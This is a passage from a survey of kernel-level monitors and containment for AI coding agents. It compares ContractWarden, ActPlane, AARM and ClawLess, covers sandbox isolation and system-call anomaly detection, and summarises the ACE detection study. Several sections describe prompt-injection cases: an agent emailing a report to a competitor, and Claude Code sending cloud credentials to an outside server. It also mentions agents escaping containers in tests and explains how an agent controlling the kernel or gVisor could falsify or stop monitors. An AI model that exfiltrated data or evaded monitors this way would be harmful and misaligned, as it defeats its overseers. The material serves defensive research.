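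The type system extends Galletta's distinction between controllable and observable events to whole policies. It adds a third type, timeout, for policies that require something to happen before a deadline, where there may be no event to refuse. Only a controllable policy may use "deny" or "kill", and the other two types may only raise an alert. A policy with several clauses receives the weakest type among them.

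Galletta's rule against the SSH attack has this logical form:

always not (once (once (read key) and connect to port 22) and start program)

Here "once" means "at some point up to now". The nesting ensures that a connection counts only if the process has already read a key. All three events pass through LSM hooks, so the policy is controllable and may kill the process. If someone adds a clause requiring the process to close every file within five seconds of opening it, the whole policy becomes a timeout policy, because a missed deadline isn't an operation that the kernel can refuse. The compiler then rejects the policy until its author changes "kill" to "alert".

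ActPlane allows "kill" from tracepoints, and someone reading the rule could assume that the process dies before it does any harm. BPFence's compiler would reject that version of the rule and accept one attached to an LSM hook.

Galletta's proof that each monitor matches its written policy makes BPFence's rules easier to trust, but the core language is less suited to agent work. Once BPFence records an event, it never resets that record while the process exists. It can record that the tests have run, but not that they have run since the last edit, as the testing rule requires. It also tracks each process, container or other fixed group separately. The implementation copies a process's history to its children but, unlike ActPlane's labels, doesn't follow influence between cooperating processes. Galletta lists this as future work.

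In his tests, BPFence stopped or reported seven attack patterns and left seven similar but harmless programs alone. One harmless program per policy is weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms on a developer's machine. The nginx web server's throughput fell by 5.5%, and each remembered condition added about 19 nanoseconds to a file operation.

The two designs could work together, with a model writing rules and a type checker rejecting those that the kernel can't enforce. That would help with timing, but it wouldn't have prevented the 17 false alarms that overly broad rules caused in ActPlane's test. The kernel can enforce a rule that blocks every write to a project, even if the rule should only block writes to one directory. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the rule with what the project's maintainers meant.

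## The case for limits that only a human can authorise

ContractWarden requires a person to compare an agent's limits with what people want before the agent starts. Cui and colleagues, who also built Agent-Warden, presented it in September 2026. A model may propose the limits for a task, but a person must confirm each one. A launcher holds the agent's first process until the confirmed limits are in force.

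*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also has rules that the agent can't remove. These are the rules that the kernel receives before the agent starts, whether a person or another model wrote them. Cui and colleagues, however, trust the model that proposes limits no more than they trust the agent, since mistakes and injected instructions could affect both.

### Three choices for each asset

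A person keeps a list of assets, the files and directories that need a decision. For each task, a contract assigns one of three actions to every asset on the list:

- `allow` adds no restriction, though ordinary file permissions still apply.
- `deny` makes the kernel refuse to open, create, shorten, delete or rename the asset.
- `no_egress` lets a process use the asset locally, but the process then loses its network access.

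The third choice suits data that the agent needs but must not send anywhere, such as customer records it has to summarise. A list of approved hosts can't express this limit, because the limit depends on what a process has already read.

The proposing model receives the assets' names and descriptions and doesn't need their locations on disk. Once a person has confirmed the actions, a privileged program matches them to the real files. It rejects a contract that omits an asset, includes one twice or names one that isn't on the list, so the model can't loosen the limits by leaving out an asset.

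### Holding the process at a gate

If a monitor installs its rules after a process has started, the process can act before the rules apply. ContractWarden avoids this in five steps:

1. A launcher creates a child process, which waits at a gate without running any of the agent's code.
2. The launcher obtains a pidfd, a descriptor that refers to this particular process even if the kernel later reuses its process ID.
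3. The launcher sends the pidfd and the contract to a privileged background program, the daemon, which checks the sender and confirms that the pidfd matches the process ID.
4. The daemon writes the limits into eBPF maps, attaches the task's mark to the child and reads the installed state back.
5. If everything is in place, the launcher opens the gate and the agent's program starts.

If any step fails, the child stays blocked and the daemon undoes its changes. Unless the daemon reads the state back, a failed write could leave an agent running with only part of its contract enforced.

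### How states combine

Every process or file that ContractWarden tracks has a state with two parts, ⟨L, E⟩. L contains one bit for each of up to 64 tasks and records which tasks have influenced the process or file. E is a single bit, and a process with E = 1 can't use the network. Two states combine by

⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩

where ∨ keeps every bit that is 1 on either side.

Suppose a process in one task has the state ⟨01, 0⟩ (only two of the 64 task bits are shown). It opens a file with the state ⟨10, 1⟩, which another task wrote after reading restricted data. The process now has the state ⟨11, 1⟩, so it can't use the network. The `deny` rules of both tasks also apply to it, because the kernel compares a process's task bits with those stored for each denied asset.

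States combine when a process creates another process or gains read or write access to a file. States also pass through pipes and through Unix-domain sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. Cui and colleagues dropped Agent-Warden's rule that marks a process when its child exits, which removes one way for marks to spread to unrelated work.

### A connection opened before the read

Suppose an agent has to summarise customer records. The model proposes `allow` for `customers.csv` because the task needs the file, but the person changes it to `no_egress`. The person also confirms `deny` for `release.key`, which signs the company's software. The agent then runs a Python script.

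| Event | Does the kernel allow it? | The process's E bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The script connects to a reporting server | Yes | 0 |
| It sends a status message | Yes | 0 |
| It tries to open `release.key` | No | 0 |
| It opens `customers.csv` | Yes | 1 |
| It tries to send data over the connection it already has | No | 1 |
| It writes `totals.txt`, which takes on the script's state | Yes | 1 |
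| A second process, with E = 0 until now, opens `totals.txt` | Yes | 1 |
| The second process tries to connect to the server | No | 1 |

The first refused transmission used an existing connection. ContractWarden can stop such a transmission because it checks each attempt to send as well as each call to `connect`. The kernel sets the E bit in the same step that lets the script open the file, so the script cannot send anything between opening the file and the bit being set.

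The restriction applies to `totals.txt` even if the file contains only one number that anyone may see. ContractWarden tracks access, not content, so it can't distinguish a harmless total from a copy of the records. Cui and colleagues suggest a trusted release step for such files but haven't built one.

The network ban is also a problem for agents that use a hosted model. ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations, so a process with E = 1 can't reach the model's provider. If the harness opens `customers.csv` itself, it can't send its next prompt. If a child process reads the file and returns its output through a pipe, the rules, taken literally, pass the restriction to the harness. A harness outside ContractWarden's control could keep its connection, but the records might then reach the provider in the next prompt. Cui and colleagues leave realistic agent workloads for future work,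 so their tests don't show how a deployment would handle this.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit to an agent's commands. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, traces its system calls and holds outgoing requests at a local proxy. It keeps the file changes and forwards the requests only if the policy permits them. Users label files, for example as "public" or "sensitive", and a copy inherits its source's label. If a command prints a sensitive file, the label also passes to the agent's context (the text the model works from) and restricts later commands. A policy can still permit requests to approved hosts.

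In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack it could model and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless sessions. This suggests that limiting what an agent can send after it reads sensitive data needn't disrupt much ordinary coding. The figures exclude attacks through databases or background services that Tether couldn't trace, and attacks that involve no forbidden flow of data. Tether also depends on someone labelling the right files beforehand.

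### What the 570 test runs establish

Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties of ContractWarden 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They judged each run by what the kernel returned and what happened to the files and connections, so a correct log entry wasn't enough. The properties fall into four groups:

- **Isolation:** A restriction on one task doesn't affect another, and a new process doesn't inherit the state of an old one with the same process ID.
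- **Propagation:** The state passes through forks, files, pipes and local sockets.
- **Enforcement:** The kernel refuses to send restricted data through any of four system calls, and a refused file operation leaves nothing behind.
- **Lifecycle:** Six kinds of faulty setup all leave the agent's program unstarted, and removing a rule doesn't lift a restriction that a process already has.

These results show that the software follows its own specification on the paths its developers thought to test. Repetition mainly helps find timing faults, and 30 passes can't rule out a rare one. If the runs were independent, they could easily have missed a fault that appeared in fewer than one run in ten.

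They also ran the 19 tests once each on one fixed release of ActPlane. It passed nine, partly passed four and failed three. It didn't support two of the properties and handled another differently. For example, it had no check at the moment of sending, and it left an empty file behind when it refused to create one. Cui and colleagues caution that they derived the properties from ContractWarden's aims, and that the tests leave out much of what ActPlane can do, such as enforcing the order of events.

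### Overhead on a file-heavy workload

The performance test used the same file operations for both systems, in a virtual machine and on a physical machine. The table gives the median increase in running time across 30 trials.

| Machine | Workload | ContractWarden | Frozen ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Reading an unrestricted file | 12.0% | 33.4% |
| Virtual | Reading a protected file | 12.9% | 61.0% |
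| Virtual | Using 14 assets | 12.3% | 52.4% |
| Physical | Reading an unrestricted file | 58.3% | 136.9% |
| Physical | Reading a protected file | 61.5% | 170.7% |
| Physical | Using 14 assets | 35.8% | 179.0% |

ContractWarden added about 1.8 seconds to reading the unrestricted file in the virtual machine and 0.5 seconds on the physical machine. The percentage overhead was still lower in the virtual machine because the read took 14.9 seconds there without a monitor, compared with 0.8 seconds on the physical machine.

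ActPlane's slowdown here is far above the 1.9% to 8.4% that its developers, Zheng and colleagues, reported, mainly because the workloads differ. Cui and colleagues' benchmark opens, reads and closes files continuously, without pausing for a model to reply. Zheng and colleagues replayed an agent's tool actions and attribute the low overhead to pauses for model inference, which they say last 2 to 10 seconds per turn. Their other workload, a build of the Linux kernel, had no such pauses but spent much of its time compiling. When they timed single operations, one ActPlane rule increased the time to open a file by 114%, from 0.58 to 1.24 microseconds. That is close to the lower end of what Cui and colleagues measured on the physical machine, so the two sets of results are compatible.

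For an agent, the absolute delay is more useful than either percentage. In a separate test with a million rounds of opening, reading and closing a file, ContractWarden added about a quarter of a microsecond per round. At that rate, a build that opened 100,000 files would take about 0.03 seconds longer. Most of the delay came from loading the monitor and tracking processes, and the asset rules added little. Loading the monitor also slowed programs it wasn't tracking by 8% to 14% in this test, so other file-heavy work on the machine slows down too. Cui and colleagues haven't measured the effect on network traffic or on starting processes.

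### What the guarantee leaves out

ContractWarden can enforce a contract correctly and still let an agent cause harm. It does not protect assets missing from the list, such as a forgotten backup of the customer records. It also enforces poor choices, so a person who confirms `allow` for the wrong file removes that file's protection. Cui and colleagues assume the confirmation is genuine, so a deployment has to ensure that it came from a person rather than a program.

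The state doesn't pass through every channel between processes or every kind of device, and data could leave through a path that ContractWarden doesn't track. The guarantee also depends on the kernel being intact and the agent having no root access.

The prototype has size limits that could matter in practice:

- A contract can't cover more than 4,096 files and directories after ContractWarden has expanded the directories. A single directory of JavaScript libraries can exceed this.
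- A rule for a directory doesn't reach files created 32 or more levels below it.
- ContractWarden can't safely reuse one of its 64 task positions when a task ends, because a file may still have the old task's bit. An agent service that starts a new task for every request could use them all in a day.

A restart would presumably also erase the marks on intermediate files, as it does in Agent-Warden.

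### Human effort and human error

With a contract, a person makes one decision per asset before the task, whereas many coding agents ask for approval while they work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention. According to Forkast, users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides more direct evidence from 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

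Nobody has measured how long people take to confirm a ContractWarden contract, or how often they choose well. Cui and colleagues left both the model's proposal and the human confirmation out of their timings. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a rule costs about $11 in engineer time to write by hand, compared with 3 cents for a model to write. Confirming one of three choices should take much less time than writing a rule, but a person has to do it for each task. A company could reuse earlier contracts for similar tasks, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. An old contract may therefore be a poor guide to what its author wants now.

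Setting rules in advance doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of these, while people who first set general rules blocked 40%. The rule-setters could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about.

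ContractWarden has no "ask" option, so people must decide before the agent starts. This prevents the postponement that weakened the rules in Yan's study, but people who would rather wait may choose badly. `no_egress` gives them a cautious option that doesn't stop the work. A hurried person may still accept `allow` because the model proposed it, and nobody has tested how often that happens.

People also approve harmful actions when each step looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor the totals from a set of invoices, but not the invoices themselves. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the approved auditor. In the paper's experiment with 80 people, reviewers approved 24% to 55% of unsafe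 requests, depending on how much the interface showed them.

A `no_egress` rule on the raw invoices would have blocked the file even if nobody noticed the problem. It would also have blocked the legitimate totals, because the agent computed them from the same rows. Someone would have to send the totals from outside the restricted task, or ContractWarden would need a release step, which it lacks.

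### Coverage and a division of labour

Agent-written rules cover a wider range of behaviour. ActPlane can require tests before a commit, while ContractWarden can only restrict files and the network. An agent that reads the repository may also find a sensitive file that a person forgot, whereas ContractWarden's proposing model can only suggest actions for assets already on the list. But a model's rules can be too broad or too narrow, as ActPlane's false alarms and missed violations showed. Neither team tested human-confirmed and model-written limits on the same tasks, so it isn't known which kind contains more errors.

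The two approaches can be combined. A person could confirm limits for the few assets whose loss would be hard to repair, and the agent could add its own rules about tests and working directories within those limits. ActPlane's domains already allow this, although they don't require a person to confirm the limits. ContractWarden could also give the agent explanations, as ActPlane does, because an agent that doesn't know why it lost network access may waste the rest of the session trying to restore it.

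## The case that kernel monitoring is not enough

ContractWarden and ActPlane differ over who should write an agent's rules, but both enforce the rules in the same kernel that runs the agent's programs. Critics object that system calls don't show whether an action serves the user's request, and that an attacker who takes control of the kernel also controls any monitor inside it. These problems need separate remedies, such as a better record of the request for the first and a separate kernel for the second.

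### Two sessions with the same system calls

Herman Errico's February 2026 specification, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, includes an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. Suppose one agent does this, while another follows a hidden instruction in the sales folder and emails the report to a competitor. Both agents use the company's mail server.

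| Step | The kernel's record in both sessions | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the folder | Python opens `q3_sales.csv` and `notes.txt` | In the second session, the note contains a hidden instruction |
| Write the report | Python writes `report.pdf` | Nothing |
| Connect | Python connects to the mail server | Nothing |
| Send | Python sends about 200 KB of encrypted data | The recipient |

The system calls are the same because the recipient's address is inside the encrypted data. A kernel rule that allows the last step permits the leak, and a rule that blocks it, such as ContractWarden's `no_egress`, would also block the report the user asked for.

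A system that follows AARM instead intercepts the agent's call to the email tool, which includes the recipient, before the tool runs. It also keeps a context C, which starts with the user's request and grows with each action:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

Here aₙ is the action, oₙ is its output, and δₙ contains signals derived from them, such as how sensitive the data is. A policy takes the next action together with the context and returns one of five decisions:

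- **Allow:** the action runs unchanged.
- **Deny:** the action doesn't run.
- **Modify:** the action runs with different parameters.
- **Step up:** the action waits for a person's approval.
- **Defer:** the action waits because the context is insufficient or contradictory.

A system has to defer an action, for example, when a rule requires information that the session doesn't yet contain, or when two rules of equal priority conflict. Later actions that depend on the deferred one also wait, but unrelated work can continue. If the uncertainty isn't resolved within a time limit, the system denies the action by default.

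For the sales report, a policy could deny email to outside addresses once the agent has read confidential data. This would stop the leak and still let the requested report through. But if the user had asked the agent to send the report to an outside auditor, the tool call could be identical to one caused by a hidden instruction in another session. Only the user's request would distinguish the two. Errico proposes denying such actions by default, but allowing them or asking a person when the context supports them.

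### Why a kernel-only product can't conform

Errico rates kernel monitors as strong on absolute prohibitions and weak on denials that depend on context, and he considers permissions that depend on context infeasible for them. A kernel monitor could flag an action for deferral, but it would need information from elsewhere to decide whether to allow it. A conforming system has to support all four kinds of decision, so he recommends kernel monitoring only as a backstop. The main control would be a gateway for tool calls, code inside the agent framework, or a hook provided by the agent's vendor.

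Errico goes too far when he writes that a kernel monitor has no access to context. AgentSight already uses eBPF to read prompts and replies from the encryption library, and Gopalakrishna's system reads data there before it leaves. An eBPF product could obtain both the request and the recipient this way. It would also have to maintain the session's context and judge the email before it is sent, which AgentSight doesn't do. A vendor that added all this would have built the context-aware layer that Errico requires, so he excludes kernel-only products partly by definition.

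Access to the request doesn't settle what the user wants either. AARM recommends measuring how far an action aₙ has drifted from the original request r₀:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

The function "embed" turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Two emails with the same report but different recipients would probably score almost the same, so an explicit rule about recipients would be more useful. Errico sets no universal threshold and leaves open whether anyone can build a reliable classifier of intent. He also reports no experiments, so his case against kernel-only products is based on what information they can obtain, not on a comparison of how well they work.

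The exclusion could still influence what companies buy. Errico writes in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (2026) that he developed the specification while working at Vanta, a compliance-software company. The specification now belongs to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, where he co-chairs the AARM working group. In April 2026, the AARM registry listed 42 companies, but only three had passed the independent review needed to call a product conformant.

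### Prohibitions that don't depend on the request

Defenders of kernel rules can reply that a system should refuse some actions whatever the reason for them, and Errico agrees. Under AARM, a system evaluates forbidden actions regardless of context, so an attacker can't get one approved by inventing a good reason.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that supports this reply. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Comparing Claude's actions with the user's request would not have exposed the theft, because the request included that step. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections could have stopped it,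 since they apply "regardless of intent". Kernel rules can enforce both kinds of limit.

The kernel can't recognise every forbidden action. In one of Errico's examples, an agent deletes a production database by sending a command over a database connection. The kernel can't distinguish that command from any other write to a socket. His "strong" rating therefore applies only to prohibitions that can be expressed in terms of files, addresses or system calls.

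Anthropic describes another leak that a rule about destinations would have allowed. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to those servers with an attacker's access key, which would put them in the attacker's account. The proxy checked the destination and let the upload through. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. This rule doesn't depend on intent either, but enforcing it requires the content of the request, which isn't available to a rule on `connect`.

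Checks on tool calls, by contrast, can miss what a tool does once it runs. *AgentKernel* describes a malicious tool whose parameters pass inspection but which then starts child processes or opens resources it never declared. A kernel rule can still restrict what those processes do. This is a good reason to use both layers, and King and colleagues' measurements also generally favoured combined evidence.

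### When the agent shares the monitor's kernel

AARM lists the operating system among the components it trusts. If that trust is misplaced, adding context to the decision doesn't help. eBPF programs, LSM hooks and seccomp filters all run as part of the kernel. An attacker who can run code with the kernel's privileges could change a monitor's data or stop it, and no rule inside that kernel could reliably prevent or report this. Protecting the monitor's own files and processes well would not solve the problem.

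*Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all. Alex Zenla, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Edera, similarly told LinuxInsider that a critical kernel bug can undermine eBPF, seccomp and AppArmor along with the container itself, and that the risk grows when thousands of agent sessions share a kernel. Edera sells a hypervisor that gives each workload its own kernel, so she has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Her point about shared kernels doesn't depend on Edera's product, but the LinuxInsider article gives no measurements for its claim that the product has "near-zero overhead".

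Capable AI agents have escaped from containers in controlled tests. But a monitor on the host may still record an agent that has escaped its container without gaining control of the kernel.

### ClawLess and its worst case

The *ClawLess* design (Lu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) assumes that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. It also assumes that every agent will eventually be lured into malicious behaviour, because agents keep reading unfiltered material from the internet. This second assumption is a premise for the design, not an estimate of how often this happens.

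They sort the parts of the system into four groups:

- **Trusted:** the software and hardware that ClawLess uses for enforcement, which they assume to be free of vulnerabilities.
- **Protected:** the host's kernel and other host software. These aren't malicious, but an agent could exploit flaws in them.
- **Untrusted:** the agent and the other software in its container.
- **External:** scripts and programs that the agent downloads or writes, which run in a further sandbox with fewer permissions.

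Most of the isolation comes from a user-space kernel such as gVisor, a program that handles the agent's Linux system calls in place of the host's kernel. ClawLess adds BPF programs that run at the start of each system call and pass it to a handler for that type of call. The handler for `read`, for example, looks up which file a descriptor refers to and checks the policy. An operator can replace a handler without stopping the agent.

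The policy can also depend on what the agent has already done. One rule, slightly simplified, is

Read ∈ P(file, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(socket, Agent))

where P is the set of permissions and □ means "at all later times". After the agent reads a sensitive file at time t, it can no longer send data to an outside address. Like `no_egress`, this rule would stop both the leaked sales report and the requested one. Distrusting the agent limits the damage it can do, but it doesn't supply the missing intent.

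ClawLess uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to find configurations that break such rules. For instance, it would reject one that gives a downloaded script more permissions than the agent. Lu and colleagues call policies checked this way "formally verified", but the solver doesn't prove that gVisor or the BPF handlers enforce them correctly.

If agents can attack any security mechanism, they can attack gVisor too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that software without vulnerabilities doesn't exist, and try to approximate it by keeping the trusted code small. They also attach their BPF programs to a raw tracepoint, which can't refuse a call, and they don't explain how a failed check stops the operation. They report no evaluation, so readers can't tell how many attacks ClawLess would stop, how much legitimate work it would block or how much it would slow an agent down.

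### What the host can still observe

Moving the agent off the host's kernel protects that kernel but leaves less detail in the host's record. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured this in five sandbox products. They ran two small jobs, one that only printed text and one that analyzed data in Python, 100 times each and traced the system calls that reached the host. The table shows one product of each type. The virtual machine in the table runs on Firecracker, which AWS also uses to isolate its customers' code.

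| Isolation | What handles the agent's system calls | What a host monitor receives | Host calls, printing text | Host calls, Python script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The agent's own calls | 59,705 | 908,163 |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor, running as a process on the host | The calls that gVisor makes | 74,592 | 1,300,859 |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | A separate kernel inside the virtual machine | The calls that Firecracker makes | 15,652 | 16,658 |

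In the container, the Python script caused about 15 times as many system calls as printing text did. With Firecracker, the total rose by only 6% and each job used 13 different system calls, so a host monitor could hardly have told the two jobs apart. The other two virtual-machine products showed larger increases, roughly two- and threefold, but they used only three more types of call for the heavier job.

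gVisor's high count doesn't mean that the host has a good record of the agent's work. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that the totals depend partly on where the trace attaches. Falco couldn't follow programs inside gVisor at all until 2022, because gVisor intercepted their calls before Falco's kernel module or eBPF probe could receive them, as InfoQ (2022) reported. Engineers from Google and Sysdig solved this by connecting Falco to gVisor's own stream of events. According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, this stream can cover every system call. ClawLess's BPF programs would face Falco's original problem if they ran on the host, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how they avoid it.

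The stream gives an overseer the detail back, but it comes from gVisor, the same component that isolates the agent. An agent that took over gVisor could presumably falsify the record, just as one that took over a shared kernel could. But it would still have to get past the host's kernel, where a second monitor could watch gVisor.

The same choice is starker with a virtual machine. When companies asked why their security software couldn't look inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic replied that the software found only an "opaque hypervisor process". Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An eBPF monitor can run inside the virtual machine, but then it shares a kernel with the agent again. However, an agent that takes over this kernel still hasn't reached the host.

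The host's sparse record shows little about the agent's work, but it may make a breakout easier to notice. Firecracker's seccomp filter permits only 55 system calls, and the tests used 13 of them. A Firecracker process that suddenly made an unfamiliar call would stand out far more than one odd call among a container's 900,000. Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't test this as a way to detect escapes.

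### Choosing the isolation and placing the monitors

The Kata Containers project runs containers inside light virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Superuser reports a view from the project that an agent that only summarises text may be fine in an ordinary container, but one whose actions affect the real world needs the stronger boundary of a virtual machine. Xu Wang, a co-founder of Kata, applies this requirement to any sandbox that runs code written by a model, which includes most coding agents.

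Virtual machines also have drawbacks. Lu and colleagues chose a user-space kernel partly because virtual machines make it harder for an agent to work with files and programs on the host and require high privileges to deploy. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on Macs, adds that security depends on the implementation as well as the type of isolation. A badly configured virtual machine could therefore be less safe than a well-configured container.

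If an agent needs a separate kernel, an overseer can place monitors both inside and outside its virtual machine. Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, combines Kata's virtual machines with eBPF, according to Kata Containers' *Ant Group's Cloud Workload Protection Platform (Ant CWPP)*. In this kind of setup, a monitor inside the virtual machine can record programs and files, while the host records what enters and leaves. *Tracekit Box* makes monitoring from the host easier by giving the virtual machine only the communication channels that the host chooses.

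If an agent takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine, the record kept by the monitor inside it is no longer reliable, but the host's record of connections still is. A connection that appears only in the host's record would be a reason to stop the virtual machine, unless the inner monitor's counters show that it dropped events at the time.

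## How well system-call traces separate attacks from ordinary agent work

If an agent tries to load a kernel module that its profile forbids, a monitor can report the violation without any statistical analysis. But many harmful sessions break no written rule, so the monitor has to classify the whole trace by whether it looks more like an attack or ordinary work. Researchers have studied this problem on servers since the 1990s.

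### Learning a program's normal sequences

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the order in which a program makes system calls during normal work, then counted the unfamiliar combinations in later runs. The method ignores arguments such as file names and requires no knowledge of the attack.

One worked example starts with a normal run of eight calls: `open`, `read`, `mmap`, `mmap`, `open`, `getrlimit`, `mmap`, `close`. `mmap` maps a file into memory, and `getrlimit` reads a resource limit. For each call, the monitor records which calls come one, two and three places later.

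| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | |

Suppose the fourth call in a later run is `open` instead of `mmap`. The run now contains four pairs that are missing from the table:

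- `open` three places after `open`
- `open` two places after `read`
- `open` directly after `open`
- `getrlimit` two places after `open`

A trace of L calls, compared over k places, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here L is 8 and k is 3, which gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs. Four of them are mismatches, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues mainly tested the mail program sendmail. They sent 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs. Nearly all of these pairs appeared within the first 3,000 calls. There were few distinct pairs because sendmail's calls come from fixed places in code that doesn't change. During successful attacks, 0.3% to 4.2% of the pairs were unfamiliar.

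A harmless fault scored higher than at least one attack. Two mail accounts that forwarded messages to each other in a loop produced 1.8% unfamiliar pairs, six times as many as the weakest attack. Forrest and colleagues didn't choose a threshold for raising an alarm, so their study gives no false-alarm rate.

### Why an agent has no fixed normal behaviour

They also compared other programs with sendmail's table. The file-listing program `ls` had 8.9% unfamiliar pairs, a web server had 4.8% and the file-transfer program `ftp` had 31.5%. Each of these harmless programs had a higher share of unfamiliar pairs than any of the attacks on sendmail.

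On a server this doesn't matter much, because an administrator can build a separate table for each program. But a coding agent may write a program, run it once and delete it, so no table exists for it. If the monitor compares the program with the agent's earlier work, a harmless script could look more abnormal than a break-in. A single table for the Python interpreter would, after a few hundred different scripts, accept so many combinations that few attacks would stand out. Forrest and colleagues chose programs that run as root partly because their behaviour is limited and fairly stable.

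An attack through an agent may also use only familiar calls. Reading a credential file and sending it to a server uses the same calls as reading a configuration file and downloading a package. The 1996 method was likely to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, and an agent following a hidden instruction is similar because it acts under the user's account with the user's tools.

King and colleagues tested sequence-based detection on agents in September 2026 in their Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE) study. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. One detector was trained on harmless sessions to predict the next system call, and it treated unlikely calls as suspicious, much as the sendmail monitor did. Its AUROC was 0.517.

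Three other models were given the raw stream of calls and scored between 0.553 and 0.578. The two that did not use the order of the calls did no worse than the one that did, so order added nothing measurable in these sessions. A similar model given a short summary, mostly of counts, scored 0.836, so totals such as the number of programs started were informative. King and colleagues attribute the poor result for sequences to the sessions, which are short and use many different tools.

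### The ACE sessions

The ACE study contains 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, each in a new Docker container. The tracing tool strace recorded 15 kinds of system call from every process in the agent's process tree, about 3,500 events per session. King and colleagues also saved the agent's transcript and the list of tools it had received from its Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a common standard for describing to an agent what each tool does and which arguments it takes.

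The sessions cover 17 threat models, each a way of delivering an attack. In the largest, which has just under half the sessions, the attack comes through tampered versions of 31 real MCP servers. In the others, the malicious instruction is in a file, a web page, a retrieved document, the agent's saved memory or the user's own prompt.

A session counted as an attack only if it contained a planted attack and the record showed the attack's effect. This gave 1,358 attack sessions and 2,293 comparison sessions. Of the comparison sessions, 1,225 contained no planted attack, and in another 1,002 the agent never used the malicious material. The researchers left out 396 sessions in which the agent used the malicious material but the expected effect didn't appear. Counting these as attacks changed the scores of the seven trained detectors by at most 0.045.

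The labels could favour kernel evidence because, for 70 of the 141 attack designs, the rule that confirmed the effect used only the system-call trace, which the kernel detectors also use. To check, King and colleagues looked separately at 239 attacks whose effects appeared in the application record. On attack families absent from training, most of the trained detectors they compared still did better with kernel evidence, so the labels probably don't explain the whole result.

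Each detector worked from one of three views of a session:

- **Application:** the tool list, the user's prompt and the transcript, reduced to 29 numbers such as the number of tool calls and errors.
- **Kernel:** the system-call trace, reduced to 57 numbers such as the count of each call and the number of distinct addresses contacted.
- **Combined:** all 86 numbers.

Language models received a text version of the same evidence.

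The median session started seven programs, whether or not it contained an attack. The busiest 1% of harmless sessions started at least 63 programs each, while the busiest 1% of sessions with attacks started at least 23,453. A limit on the number of programs would therefore catch a runaway loop but miss most other attacks.

### Results on unseen attack families

The researchers grouped the attacks into seven families. In the harder of their two tests, they trained each detector on six families and tested it on the seventh, repeating this so that each family was held out once. They compared ten detectors: two based on decision trees, two pretrained models for tables of numbers, three Qwen3 language models that received 14 labelled examples, and three smaller language models fine-tuned on ACE sessions. The table shows AUROC for five of the ten, with Falco's default rules as a baseline.

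| Detector | Application | Kernel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco, default rules | | 0.572 | |
| XGBoost, decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, pretrained for tables | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B, 14 examples | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

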